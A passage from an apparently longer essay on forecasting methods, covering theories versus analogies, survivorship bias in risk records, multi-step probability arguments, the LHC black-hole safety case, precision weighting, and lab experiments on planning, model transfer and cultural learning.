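Lucas was concerned with what happens when a policy changes. In *Analogies and Theories*, Gayer and Gilboa (2012) consider a forecaster who is open to both general theories and analogies with particular cases, and ask which she would come to rely on after long experience.

A theory in their model is any rule that a computer program could use to make a prediction in every period. This includes more than first-principles reasoning. "It rains whenever the morning is cloudy, and otherwise stays dry" would count even if nobody knew why it was true, as would a trend line, which is a form of precedent. An analogy is a claim that two particular periods, given the conditions in each, will have the same outcome.

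The forecaster starts by giving every theory and analogy some weight. She adds up the weights behind each possible outcome and forecasts the one with the largest total. When events contradict a theory or analogy, she drops it permanently. The rest keep their original weights, so each gains influence only when its competitors are dropped.

Suppose first that the reasoner's forecasts don't affect the outcomes, and that some program can reproduce them. Gayer and Gilboa call such a process simple, although the program may be very long. The correct theory never fails, so it keeps its weight forever. Each analogy covers only one pair of periods, so each new period needs a new set of analogies. Because the total weight is finite, the weight of these sets must shrink toward zero, and eventually the correct theory outweighs them.

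If no program can reproduce the outcomes, every theory eventually fails. Suppose the only outcomes are rain and no rain, theories and analogies each start with half the weight, and the analogies for period *t* get a weight proportional to 1/*t*². Averaged over all possible sequences, each observation eliminates half of the theories' remaining weight. After 20 observations, theories have about one two-millionth of the original total, while the analogies for the next forecast have about 1/1,300. Gayer and Gilboa prove that analogies dominate in nearly all complex cases, provided that the weight of later analogies doesn't shrink too fast.

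Gayer and Gilboa use the weather as an example. Meteorologists have very good models for predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day a year from now they can do little better than the average of past years, which is a form of reasoning from cases. Gayer and Gilboa suggest that the weather is simple over days and complex over years. A forecaster can therefore need both models and past cases for the same subject, depending on how far ahead she is predicting.

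These results are not a guide to accuracy. If the outcomes are flips of a fair coin, analogies come to dominate but still predict no better than chance. The model's standard for theories is also very strict, because a single error eliminates them. A weather model that was right nine days out of ten would probably be eliminated within a few weeks, even though its forecasts would be useful.

The results are different when the forecasters themselves produce the outcome. Suppose people want to drive on whichever side of the road most others choose, and all give the same weights to the same conjectures. Whatever most of them predict then comes true. If they all predicted by analogy, say by picking the side that had been most common so far, a short program could describe their predictions. That program is itself a theory, and it would always be right, so the drivers would eventually switch to it.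 Gayer and Gilboa conclude that analogies can't dominate forever in such a process and that theories probably will, which may help explain how social norms form. They don't prove that theories always come to dominate, since ties between predictions can produce a pattern that no program describes.

Drivers gain by doing what others expect, so their reactions create a regularity and keep it going. In the Phillips curve example, firms produced more only because inflation had surprised them, so people's reactions destroyed the regularity.

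Prices in financial markets depend both on what traders predict and on outside news. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and that in 1% of periods a random shock determines the outcome instead of the traders' prediction. Even a theory that always matches the traders' prediction then has a 0.5% chance of failing in each period. It has about a 61% chance of lasting 100 periods but less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000. Traders may rely on one theory for a long time, see it fail, and go back to analogies until another theory seems to fit. If the shocks continue at the same rate, traders eventually rely mostly on analogies.

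These are all long-run results, and the long run may be far longer than any career. Two theories can agree for a thousand periods and differ on the next one, and the forecaster in the model has no way to tell when that is about to happen. Reasoning also takes no effort in the model, so the model can show which kind of reasoning would prevail under that condition, but not when a theory is worth the work of finding it.

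### Patterns in random data

A forecaster looking for a break in a past pattern can usually find one. *A Unified Model of Induction* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2009) uses a closely related model to show that even random data can make a theory look plausible.

In this model, each rule predicts that the outcome will always be the same from a given period on. Suppose a coin lands tails once and then heads five times. A rule that predicts only heads could have started at any of the last five flips or could start with the next one, so six such rules fit the flips so far. Only one rule predicts tails, and it starts with the next flip. If all the rules have equal weight, they favour heads by six to one, and early in the sequence the analogies in this example have too little weight to change the forecast. Runs like this are common even with a fair coin, which has about an 80% chance of giving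 at least six identical results in a row in 100 flips.

Each of these rules lets the forecaster ignore everything before its starting point. Gilboa and colleagues mention the belief that the Second World War was the last war in Europe. People could hold this belief despite the many earlier wars by supposing that a new era had begun. They may be right, but a run of recent results is weak evidence for a structural break unless someone can also explain what changed and why it would have that effect.

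Giving more weight to past cases protects against this error but makes forecasters miss real trends. If a quantity has risen steadily from 1 to 10, its past values average 5.5, and someone who forecasts by averaging will be too low every time. Gilboa and colleagues therefore recommend a balance between the two methods but don't say how to find it.

### Records that only survivors can keep

Some records leave out the worst outcomes because nobody would have survived to write them down. Ćirković and colleagues argue that this makes history look safer than it was. Suppose 1,000 planets like ours each had a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption that kills everyone nine times out of ten. About 500 planets would have the eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption gives 550 inhabited planets. Only 9% of those would have an eruption in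 their past, although the true risk was 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

If a type of eruption always killed everyone, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, whether the risk was large or small. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to cause extinction, people should place no confidence in estimates based on history.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this correction and argues that long survival is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a fatal eruption in each period is either 1% or 50%. A planet has about a 90% chance of surviving ten periods at the lower risk and a 0.1% chance at the higher one, so anyone who finds that it has survived should strongly favour the lower figure.

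According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 shows how few eruptions survivors should expect to find in their past if they already know the risk. People who want to infer the risk from their past also have to count their survival as evidence. He shows that in a long record this evidence cancels out the shortage of eruptions, so the frequency they observe is a fair estimate of the risk.

The two sides disagree about whether people can use their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied the Earth's history and would still be alive if an eruption had destroyed the Earth. She can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. A human who knows everything she knows has no good reason to reach a different conclusion. This argument seems right, although it relies on a view about how to reason from one's own existence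 that Thomas admits is controversial among philosophers.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take a position in between, accepting that the bias could exist but finding that it would usually be small. If the risk of extinction were very high, the few species that managed to develop science would mostly have done so unusually fast, before disaster struck, and would look back on a short history, whereas ours is long. When they modelled the development of science as a single chance event, correcting for the bias raised their upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The record became useless only if science always needed a fixed and very long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

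A short record is still weak evidence about the size of a risk. Ten periods without a disaster are likely whether the risk is 1% per period (a 90% chance) or 2% (82%), so they hardly help to tell the two apart. Selecting survivors afterwards is also still a mistake. In one of Thomas's examples, a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. He would have found the same whatever they ate. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned something about the diet.

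For some dangers, scientists can avoid the dispute by studying the cause directly. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers now learn more about the risk of an impact by searching for asteroids near Earth than by counting and dating old craters.

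## How chains of reasoning fail and how to weigh them against a base rate

Predicting an impact from an asteroid's orbit takes a chain of reasoning, and an error at any step can make the prediction wrong. Suppose an argument has ten steps and each is 95% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. The chance that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%. To be 95% sure of a ten-step argument, someone has to be about 99.5% sure of each step.

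If an argument has a 60% chance of being sound, its conclusion can be more than 60% likely, because it may be true even if the argument is unsound. If the conclusion would have been 50% likely without the argument, its probability is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. But a plan that needs ten things to happen fails if any one of them doesn't.

Holden Karnofsky discusses a chain of this kind in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), published by GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten conditions that together would justify signing up for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson thought each was 50% to 80% likely, and multiplying the ten probabilities gives a result between 0.1% and 11%. Karnofsky worries that one of the ten may have a probability of only 1 in 100,000, or that Hanson may have overlooked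 an unlikely condition. Either mistake would make the result far too high.

### How long lists can mislead

The opposite mistake is also common. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to roughly 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, accepts that a low initial estimate may have been reasonable but thinks Silver's method was wrong.

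His main complaint is that when people estimate the later stages, they don't properly imagine that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be popular, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or unpopular, with a 10% chance. Seen from the start, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing each of the six stages, and multiplying these gives 1.6%. But the true chance of passing all six is about 27%, because a popular candidate will probably pass most of them. A candidate who has passed four is almost certainly popular and has an 81% chance of passing the other two.

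People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps are each 99% likely, the whole chain is about 90% likely, but someone who never goes above 90% for a single step will estimate about 35%. A sceptic can lower the estimate further by splitting the steps. A list of required steps may also leave out other routes to the same outcome. If a traveller can arrive by plane or by train, and each independently has a 50% chance of getting her there on time, her chance of arriving on time is 75%. Yudkowsky doubts that alternative routes made much difference in Silver's case, though he has often seen people neglect them in other cases.

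Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends never using the method. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes the earlier successes into account, and one reader who had competed in a forecasting tournament replied that the best forecasters there did it all the time. Listing alternative routes to an outcome can make the estimate too high, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give about 10% in total, but someone who cautiously rates each at 10% will get 65%.

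It helps to imagine that the early steps succeeded and ask why. Another reader did this with a cryonics estimate of about 30 steps, which gave freezing and storage only a 3% chance of going well. If they did go well, the most likely reason might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that somebody would develop a way to revive people.

### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

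When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the figure assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if it is sound. The expert supplies only P(X | A).

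In their example, the expert's figure is one in a billion. They suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possible flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, bringing the total to just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. If the expert refined the calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change, so checking the argument would be a better use of effort.

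Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into those of theory, model and calculation. To predict an asteroid's path, an astronomer might use Newton's theory of gravity, build a model from the asteroid's position and speed, and then do the arithmetic. The theory only has to be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's usually is for asteroids. The model may leave something out, such as the pull of another planet, and the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test made this kind of error. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% likely to be adequate given that the theory is, and the arithmetic 99% likely to be right, the chance of at least one failure is about 2.1%.

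Ord and colleagues use precedent to estimate how often arguments fail. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These are rather distant reference classes for theoretical physics, and Ord and colleagues accept that errors may be rarer in the hard sciences. But a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it.

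They answer several objections. Extra uncertainty could lower a probability as well as raise it, but when the expert's figure is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. An argument can never be certain, but a second, independent argument can greatly reduce the chance that every argument fails. Their reasoning also doesn't forbid harmless acts like dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way this could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems equally risky. Their own paper could be mistaken too, but even a 90% chance that the expert's figure should stand would leave an estimate of about one in ten million, a hundred times that figure.

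The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A). A sensible starting point is the probability one would have given X without the argument, which a base rate can inform. Suppose an engineer calculates that a new type of dam has a one in a billion chance of failing each year, while one in 10,000 existing dams fails each year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the calculation is flawed, in which case the new dam is as risky as existing ones. The new dam's overall chance of failing is then about one in a million each year.

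### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the physics laboratory CERN started up near Geneva in 2008. Some theories with extra dimensions of space implied that its collisions could create microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one might stay inside the Earth and consume it. Physicists argued from both theory and precedent that this wouldn't happen.

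According to the theoretical argument, such a black hole would disappear almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes give off radiation and evaporate. Quantum mechanics also implies that an object made by colliding ordinary particles can decay back into them. But nobody had directly observed Hawking's radiation.

The precedent came from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have hit the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays had struck with at least the energy of the collider's collisions, equivalent to about 100,000 times the collider's whole planned programme.

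A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so anything it creates keeps moving very fast, while the collider's beams meet head-on and can create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, found that this difference doesn't matter for electrically charged black holes, because the Earth or the Sun would stop even fast ones. Neutral ones would pass straight through both, so the Earth's survival is little evidence that they are safe.

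Giddings and Mangano therefore looked for a better precedent in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop neutral black holes too. In the theories concerned, gravity becomes unusually strong below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the solar system's natural lifetime to seriously harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that are over a billion years old. Every possible distance falls in at least one of these ranges. They assumed that black holes grow as fast as is plausible in the Earth and as slowly as is plausible in the stars.

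The repaired precedent doesn't need black holes to evaporate, so an error in Hawking's theory wouldn't undermine it. But it needs a long calculation of its own, and some of the same people worked on both arguments. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Johnson points out that the safety assessors had ties to CERN and that one of them, John Ellis, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion". If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that their authors share a blind spot that ruins both, that chance becomes about a hundred times higher.

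The case for safety had also changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but in 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. Johnson argued in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that CERN's assessors relied in 2003 on the argument that black holes would evaporate, then retreated almost entirely to the cosmic-ray argument in 2008. That is a little unfair, since in 2008 Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second argument, and they praised Giddings and Mangano for doing so. But the 1999 assurance was mistaken, which is a good reason not to treat any single argument as certain.

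Ord and colleagues still thought the safety case incomplete. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good grounds for a figure that low. One reply is that even if the argument were flawed, a disaster would also require gravity to be strong enough at the collider's energies to produce black holes, and the black holes to be stable and lose their charge. At 10% each, these three conditions give 0.1%, just under the limit. But Yudkowsky's complaint applies to this multiplication. If black holes turned out to be stable, physicists would have misunderstood something basic about them, and might also be wrong about how they lose charge.

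The collider's uneventful operation since 2008 doesn't prove that it is safe, because in one of the scenarios that Giddings and Mangano ruled out using evidence from stars, a black hole would have taken at least tens of thousands of years to consume the Earth.

### Weighting estimates by their precision

The formula of Ord and colleagues suits an argument that either holds or fails. Many estimates are just more or less accurate, such as an estimate of how long a project will take. If a model and a reference class give different answers, and their errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best combination weights each answer by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

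combined estimate = (*b* / *s*² + *m* / *t*²) / (1 / *s*² + 1 / *t*²).

Here *b* is the average of the reference class, *m* is the model's estimate, and *s* and *t* are their standard deviations.

Suppose similar projects took 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a model of the new project gives an estimate of 4 years. If the model's estimate also has a standard deviation of 3, the two count equally and the combined estimate is 7 years. If the model's standard deviation is 1, the model gets nine times the weight and the combined estimate is 4.6 years. If the project is so unusual that the forecaster widens the reference class's standard deviation to 10, and the model's is 3, the combined estimate is about 4.5 years.

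The last two answers are almost the same, but the forecaster should not be equally confident in them. The combined standard deviation is about one year when she trusts the model and nearly three years when she only distrusts the precedent. A new situation can be a good reason to prefer a model to the precedent without being a reason to think the model is accurate.

The standard deviations are judgements. We can measure how much past projects differed from one another, but not how much the new one differs from all of them, so widening the standard deviation from 3 to 10 is a guess. The model's standard deviation is usually harder to justify, because modellers can include only the uncertainties they have thought of. For example, if we treat the guesses of Kahneman's textbook team as 2 years with a standard deviation of 0.3, and Fox's range as 8.5 years with a standard deviation of 1, the formula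 gives about 2.5 more years, but the book took eight.

Because the weights depend on the square of the standard deviation, overconfidence is very damaging. Suppose the model's true standard deviation is 6 years but the forecaster believes it is 1. Her combined estimate will typically be off by about 5.4 years, compared with 3 if she had used only the base rate. If she had trusted the model too little, she would at worst have ended up with the base rate. Overconfidence in precedent does similar damage when the new case is very different from past ones, but anyone can at least look up how much past cases varied.

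The formula also gives strange results when the two estimates are precise but far apart. If the reference class gives 10 years, the model gives 4, and each has a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives 7, which is very unlikely under either estimate. One of them is probably wrong, and it makes more sense to ask which. If the model has a 70% chance of being sound, the forecaster should plan for a 70% chance of about 4 years and a 30% chance of about 10. The average is 5.8 years, but she shouldn't expect the project to take close to 5.8 years.

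### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky distinguishes two ways of using such estimates to make decisions. In sequence thinking, a person puts every consideration into a single model and accepts whatever it implies. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several perspectives, including expert opinion and the record of similar choices, and limit the influence of the uncertain perspectives.

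He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice to allow for errors. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccination estimate, and a guess about the value of the distant future can easily be that high. A cluster thinker counts the calculation in favour of the space charity but doesn't let it outweigh the better evidence for vaccination, however large the result.

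This protects people from a model with one badly wrong number. Karnofsky gives the analogy of a drunk person who has found an argument for jumping from a height. That person would do better to give the argument little weight than to try to correct it while drunk. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and discount any that gives an extreme answer.

But cluster thinking is hard to explain or check, and it can make people dismiss good ideas because they are unusual. Karnofsky admits he was at first too sceptical of several arguments he now accepts, including the case for giving to poor countries, because he underestimated how much work had gone into them. He thinks sequence thinking is better for finding new ideas and understanding a subject deeply. He tries to use it for research and cluster thinking for the final choice, which seems sensible when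 the options have already been identified.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, justifies the limit on uncertain arguments with precision weighting. If charities are typically worth 1 unit with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation for one charity gives 1,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, the combined estimate is 1.001. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* objects that such models assume from the start that very high returns are practically impossible, and that they risk counting the prior belief twice. The first objection is serious for this example because a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 makes even a value of 20 absurdly unlikely. Karnofsky says the general result also holds for distributions that allow more extreme values. It does if the calculation is vague enough to be compatible with an ordinary value, but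 a vague calculation can still rule out ordinary values, for instance if its plausible range runs from 100 to 10,000.

People who choose the option with the highest estimate tend to overestimate its value, a further reason for scepticism known as the optimizer's curse. If ten programmes are all worth 10 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 14.6 on average. The usual remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards a prior belief. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who has written about forecasting, called this straightforward, while Karnofsky saw serious difficulties in doing it formally.

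GiveWell's 2023 *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* describes how the organisation adjusts individual inputs by judgement and also considers expert opinion and track records. One trial suggested that treating children for worms raises their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell reduces this effect by 87%. It takes the trial results for a seasonal malaria drug more or less at face value because the evidence is better. GiveWell says it doesn't know whether its adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth, since it rarely observes the true values.

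### Combining several reference classes

Muehlhauser proposes a similar compromise for forecasts in *Model Combination and Adjustment*. The forecaster takes several reference classes, weights them by how relevant they seem, and adjusts the result if she knows something specific about the case. To choose a restaurant in a strange city, she might combine online reviews, a friend's advice and her own usual tastes. If she has just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, she should change the forecast, because none of those sources accounts for the fruit's effect.

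Combining estimates from several reference classes avoids what Muehlhauser calls "reference class tennis", in which each side of a dispute insists on the class that suits it. It also makes the answer less dependent on one poor comparison. But the classes may contain many of the same cases. If three independent classes each give an estimate of 10 years with a standard deviation of 3, and a model gives 4 years with the same standard deviation, the combined estimate is 8.5 years. If the three classes are the same projects under different descriptions, they should count as one class, and the combined estimate should be 7 years.

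The final adjustment is also risky, because a forecaster can use it to bring back her original opinion. It is safest when she can name the cause, say how long its effect will last, and test it. The fruit meets these conditions easily, since she can test its effect by tasting something sour.

Muehlhauser's more serious example is the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades until the trend broke down in 2004. He thinks people who understood power use and heat could have predicted this. Some readers suspected hindsight, and a researcher who went through the industry's technical roadmaps found support for both sides. Engineers had identified the obstacles well in advance and accurately predicted when they would become serious. But the roadmaps of 2001 to 2005 gave processor speeds that turned out far too high, although the roadmaps called these targets, not predictions.

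## Laboratory experiments and tests on experimental data

The argument over processor speeds is hard to settle because the trend broke only once, and everyone discussing it now knows that it did. Experimenters, by contrast, can repeat a task hundreds of times and can often calculate how much each way of choosing would earn.

### When planning earns more than habit

Models of how the brain chooses between habit and planning, such as the one by Daw and colleagues, assume that planning takes more effort but gives better results. Researchers have mostly studied this choice with a game called the two-step task. In a space-themed version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens on that planet, who sometimes hands over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure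 drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the player has to keep learning.

Suppose a player's ship lands on the planet it rarely visits, and the player gets treasure there. Someone acting from habit will tend to take the same ship again, because it led to a reward. Someone who plans will switch to the other ship, because that one usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. Real players show a mixture of the two.

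Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, tested whether planning increases earnings in this task. They simulated players who gave planning a weight from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning), and varied how quickly the players learned and how randomly they chose. The weight on planning made practically no difference to earnings at any combination of learning speed and randomness. Two other versions of the task gave almost the same result. Many experiments on planning had therefore used a task in which planning barely affected earnings.

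Kool and colleagues identified five reasons why planning had little advantage over habit in this game. The aliens' chances of paying out differed by only about 17 percentage points on average, so a better choice gained little. The chances also changed slowly enough for habit to track them. Nearly a third of flights went to the wrong planet, even when the player had planned well. Each planet had two aliens, so a player who reached the worse planet could often still find a decent one, and habit is as good as planning at that stage. Finally, a single win or loss gives little information about an alien's true chance of paying out, so even planners were working from poor estimates.

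The researchers designed a new game without these features. Each planet has one alien, who gives or takes away a number of points, and the number changes quickly. There are two pairs of ships, and in each pair one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. Each round offers the player one pair at random. A player who plans and finds that the red planet is giving a lot of points will take the red planet's ship from either pair, while a player who relies on habit has to learn about each pair separately.

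In the simulations, fixing any one of the five features made little difference, but fixing all five made the link between planning and reward about 230 times as strong. The ratio is so large mainly because the original link was close to zero.

Kool and colleagues then recruited 406 people online to play 125 rounds of either the original game or the new one. Among the 381 whose results they analysed, the median weight on planning was 0.27 in the original game and 0.48 in the new one. People who planned more earned more in the new game, with a correlation of 0.55. In the original game the correlation was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimated that going from pure habit to pure planning would raise earnings from 0.58 to 1.25 points a round in the new game, but by less than 1% in the original.

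This suggests that people plan more when planning improves their results, as they should under the break-even rule. Earlier experiments had found several things that make people plan less, such as stress and distraction, but almost nothing that makes them plan more, perhaps because people had no reason to plan more in the original game.

But the two games differ in other ways. Predictable flights or the threat of losing points might prompt people to plan even if they never weigh the effort against the benefit, and Kool and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out. Their estimates of how much people planned also depend on a statistical model, because planning and habit lead to similar choices from one round to the next in the new game. The players practised with the ships and learned the rules beforehand, so the experiment tested whether people use a causal model they already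 have, not whether they can find one, which is usually the harder part of reasoning from first principles.

The simulations are more informative about when planning is worthwhile. Planning gains little if the options are about equally good, if a bad choice is easy to correct later, or if luck often overrides the plan. It also gains little if conditions change so fast that nobody can learn what the options are worth. In the simulations, planning helped most when conditions changed at a moderate rate.

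### Predicting how people value lotteries

The players in that study never had to apply what they had learned to a different game. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested how well theories and algorithms transfer from one group of people to another. The data came from experiments in 14 published papers, in which people said what sure amount they would consider as good as a lottery, such as a 50% chance of winning $10. There were 44 groups of participants, with an average of about 2,750 answers per group.

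One study compared two economic theories with two machine-learning algorithms. Expected utility theory, in the version tested, has one adjustable number for how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory, which grew out of work by Kahneman and Tversky, has four. It allows for the possibility that people treat gains differently from losses and misjudge probabilities.

One of the algorithms, a random forest, sorts past lotteries into sets by their prizes and probabilities, then predicts the average answer in the set that a new lottery fits. It repeats this with many different ways of sorting and averages the results. This is close to an automatic search for reference classes. The other algorithm, kernel regression, gives more weight to past lotteries that resemble the new one.

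The researchers first fitted each method to part of a group's answers and tested it on the rest. Both algorithms beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, but not by much. On average, prospect theory's errors were 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's were 21% larger.

Next, they fitted each method to one group and used it to predict another, for every pair of groups. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the smallest error any method achieved when fitted directly to the second group. A score of 1 is therefore about as good as possible. With the highest and lowest 5% of scores excluded, prospect theory and the random forest both scored 1.02 at best, but prospect theory's worst score was 2.62 and the random forest's was 6.42.

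Andrews and colleagues use a small example to show how a theory and an algorithm fitted to the same past case can differ on a new one. Suppose the only past case is a 50% chance of $10, which people valued at $3. Expected utility theory can match this by assuming a certain dislike of risk, and a simple algorithm can match it by always predicting $3. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both methods are wrong by $1. But if the new lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11, the theory predicts just under $11, while the algorithm still predicts $3, although nobody could win less than $10.

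The real data fit this explanation. Thirty of the groups came from one study, which presented almost exactly the same 27 lotteries to people in 30 countries. Among these groups, the range of raw errors was practically identical for all the methods, though some differences remained in the scaled scores. So the theories had an advantage in predicting new lotteries but little in predicting new people. When the random forest had learned from a group whose lotteries all had the same prizes, its error was typically more than five times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in other cases. Learning from three groups instead of one narrowed the gap, as one would expect if the problem was too little variety in the past cases.

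This is unusually direct evidence about when precedent fails. Relying on past cases worked slightly better than theory when the new cases resembled the old ones, but could work much worse when they didn't.

But this isn't quite a contest between precedent and first principles, because the researchers fitted the theories to past answers too, and psychologists developed prospect theory after noticing choices that expected utility theory couldn't explain. A theory adds a restriction on how people's answers to different lotteries can be related. Someone who reasons from general causes without such data has no comparable way to tune the argument or find out that it is wrong. The algorithms also don't represent a sensible person who relies on precedent very well, because such a person would notice that a lottery with a minimum prize of $10 must be worth at least $10.

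The forecast ranges also assume that each new group is like a random draw from the same population of groups. Andrews and colleagues point out that the periods before and after a policy change probably don't meet this condition. The scores in their paper therefore don't measure how well a theory would predict outcomes after the kind of change Lucas had in mind.

Liang, who co-wrote the paper, thinks researchers need more evidence to establish how broadly the result applies (*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). She mentions one similar finding, from a study of conditional cash transfer programmes, in which models based on economic theory produced better recommendations for new places than algorithms did.

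Even within a single setting, the accuracy of economic theories can vary from one problem to another. According to Liang, they predict about as well as algorithms for simple lotteries and for how often people cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They do much worse for lotteries with unknown probabilities and for people's first moves in an unfamiliar game. She considers it an open question what separates the two sets of problems. A theory's good record with one kind of decision is therefore weak evidence that it will work for another.

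### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Henrich's example of manioc suggests that a practice can become very effective without anyone knowing why it works. In 2019, researchers in Lille published a laboratory test of this idea. They gave 140 students an unfamiliar wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students worked in chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two designs and their speeds. In half of the 28 chains, students could also pass on a written theory.

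In the chains without theories, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first students to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum was about 154, so four handovers produced nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first students averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth 4.47, so their measured understanding had not improved along with the wheels.

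The wheel's speed depends on two factors. It gains speed more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off-centre in the right direction. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 32 received a theory about only one of these factors, and 18 received a theory that covered neither. Passing on theories had no clear effect on speed. Students who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried designs that fitted it, and they ended up understanding that factor better and the other one worse. With only two factors, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. In a problem with twenty factors, a theory about one of them could do more harm by drawing attention away from the other nineteen.

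But the students' designs tended to be balanced or to have more weight towards the upper right, which suggests that they had some useful intuitions. Researchers in Lyon ran a second version of the experiment and reached almost the opposite conclusion, stressing the importance of people's own reasoning about physical objects.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version of the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The speeds followed the same general trend as in the earlier versions. But the researchers argue that the task records only what people do, and can't show whether they reasoned about causes while doing it. In their view, copying and causal reasoning are inseparable.

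The criticism seems right. The Lille results show that later students could build better wheels without understanding them better than the first students did, but not that students with no understanding could have done the same. The task was also close to ideal for copying first and checking afterwards, because every attempt gave an exact speed within moments, and a bad design did no harm.

### Following other people's choices

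The students could see how fast each inherited wheel had rolled, but people often see only what others chose, not how it turned out. In 1992, the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible people in this position can all make the same mistake, in what economists call an information cascade.

An experimenter has two urns that look the same from outside. One contains two red balls and one blue, and the other contains two blue and one red. The experimenter picks an urn at random. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it in private, put it back and announce whether they think the urn is mostly red or mostly blue. If the first two people both say "red", they have probably both drawn red balls. A third person who draws a blue ball then has evidence of two reds and one blue, which makes the mostly red urn twice as likely as the other. She should say "red" too. But she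 would have said the same after drawing a red ball, so the others learn nothing from her guess. The fourth person and everybody after that are in the same position as the third.

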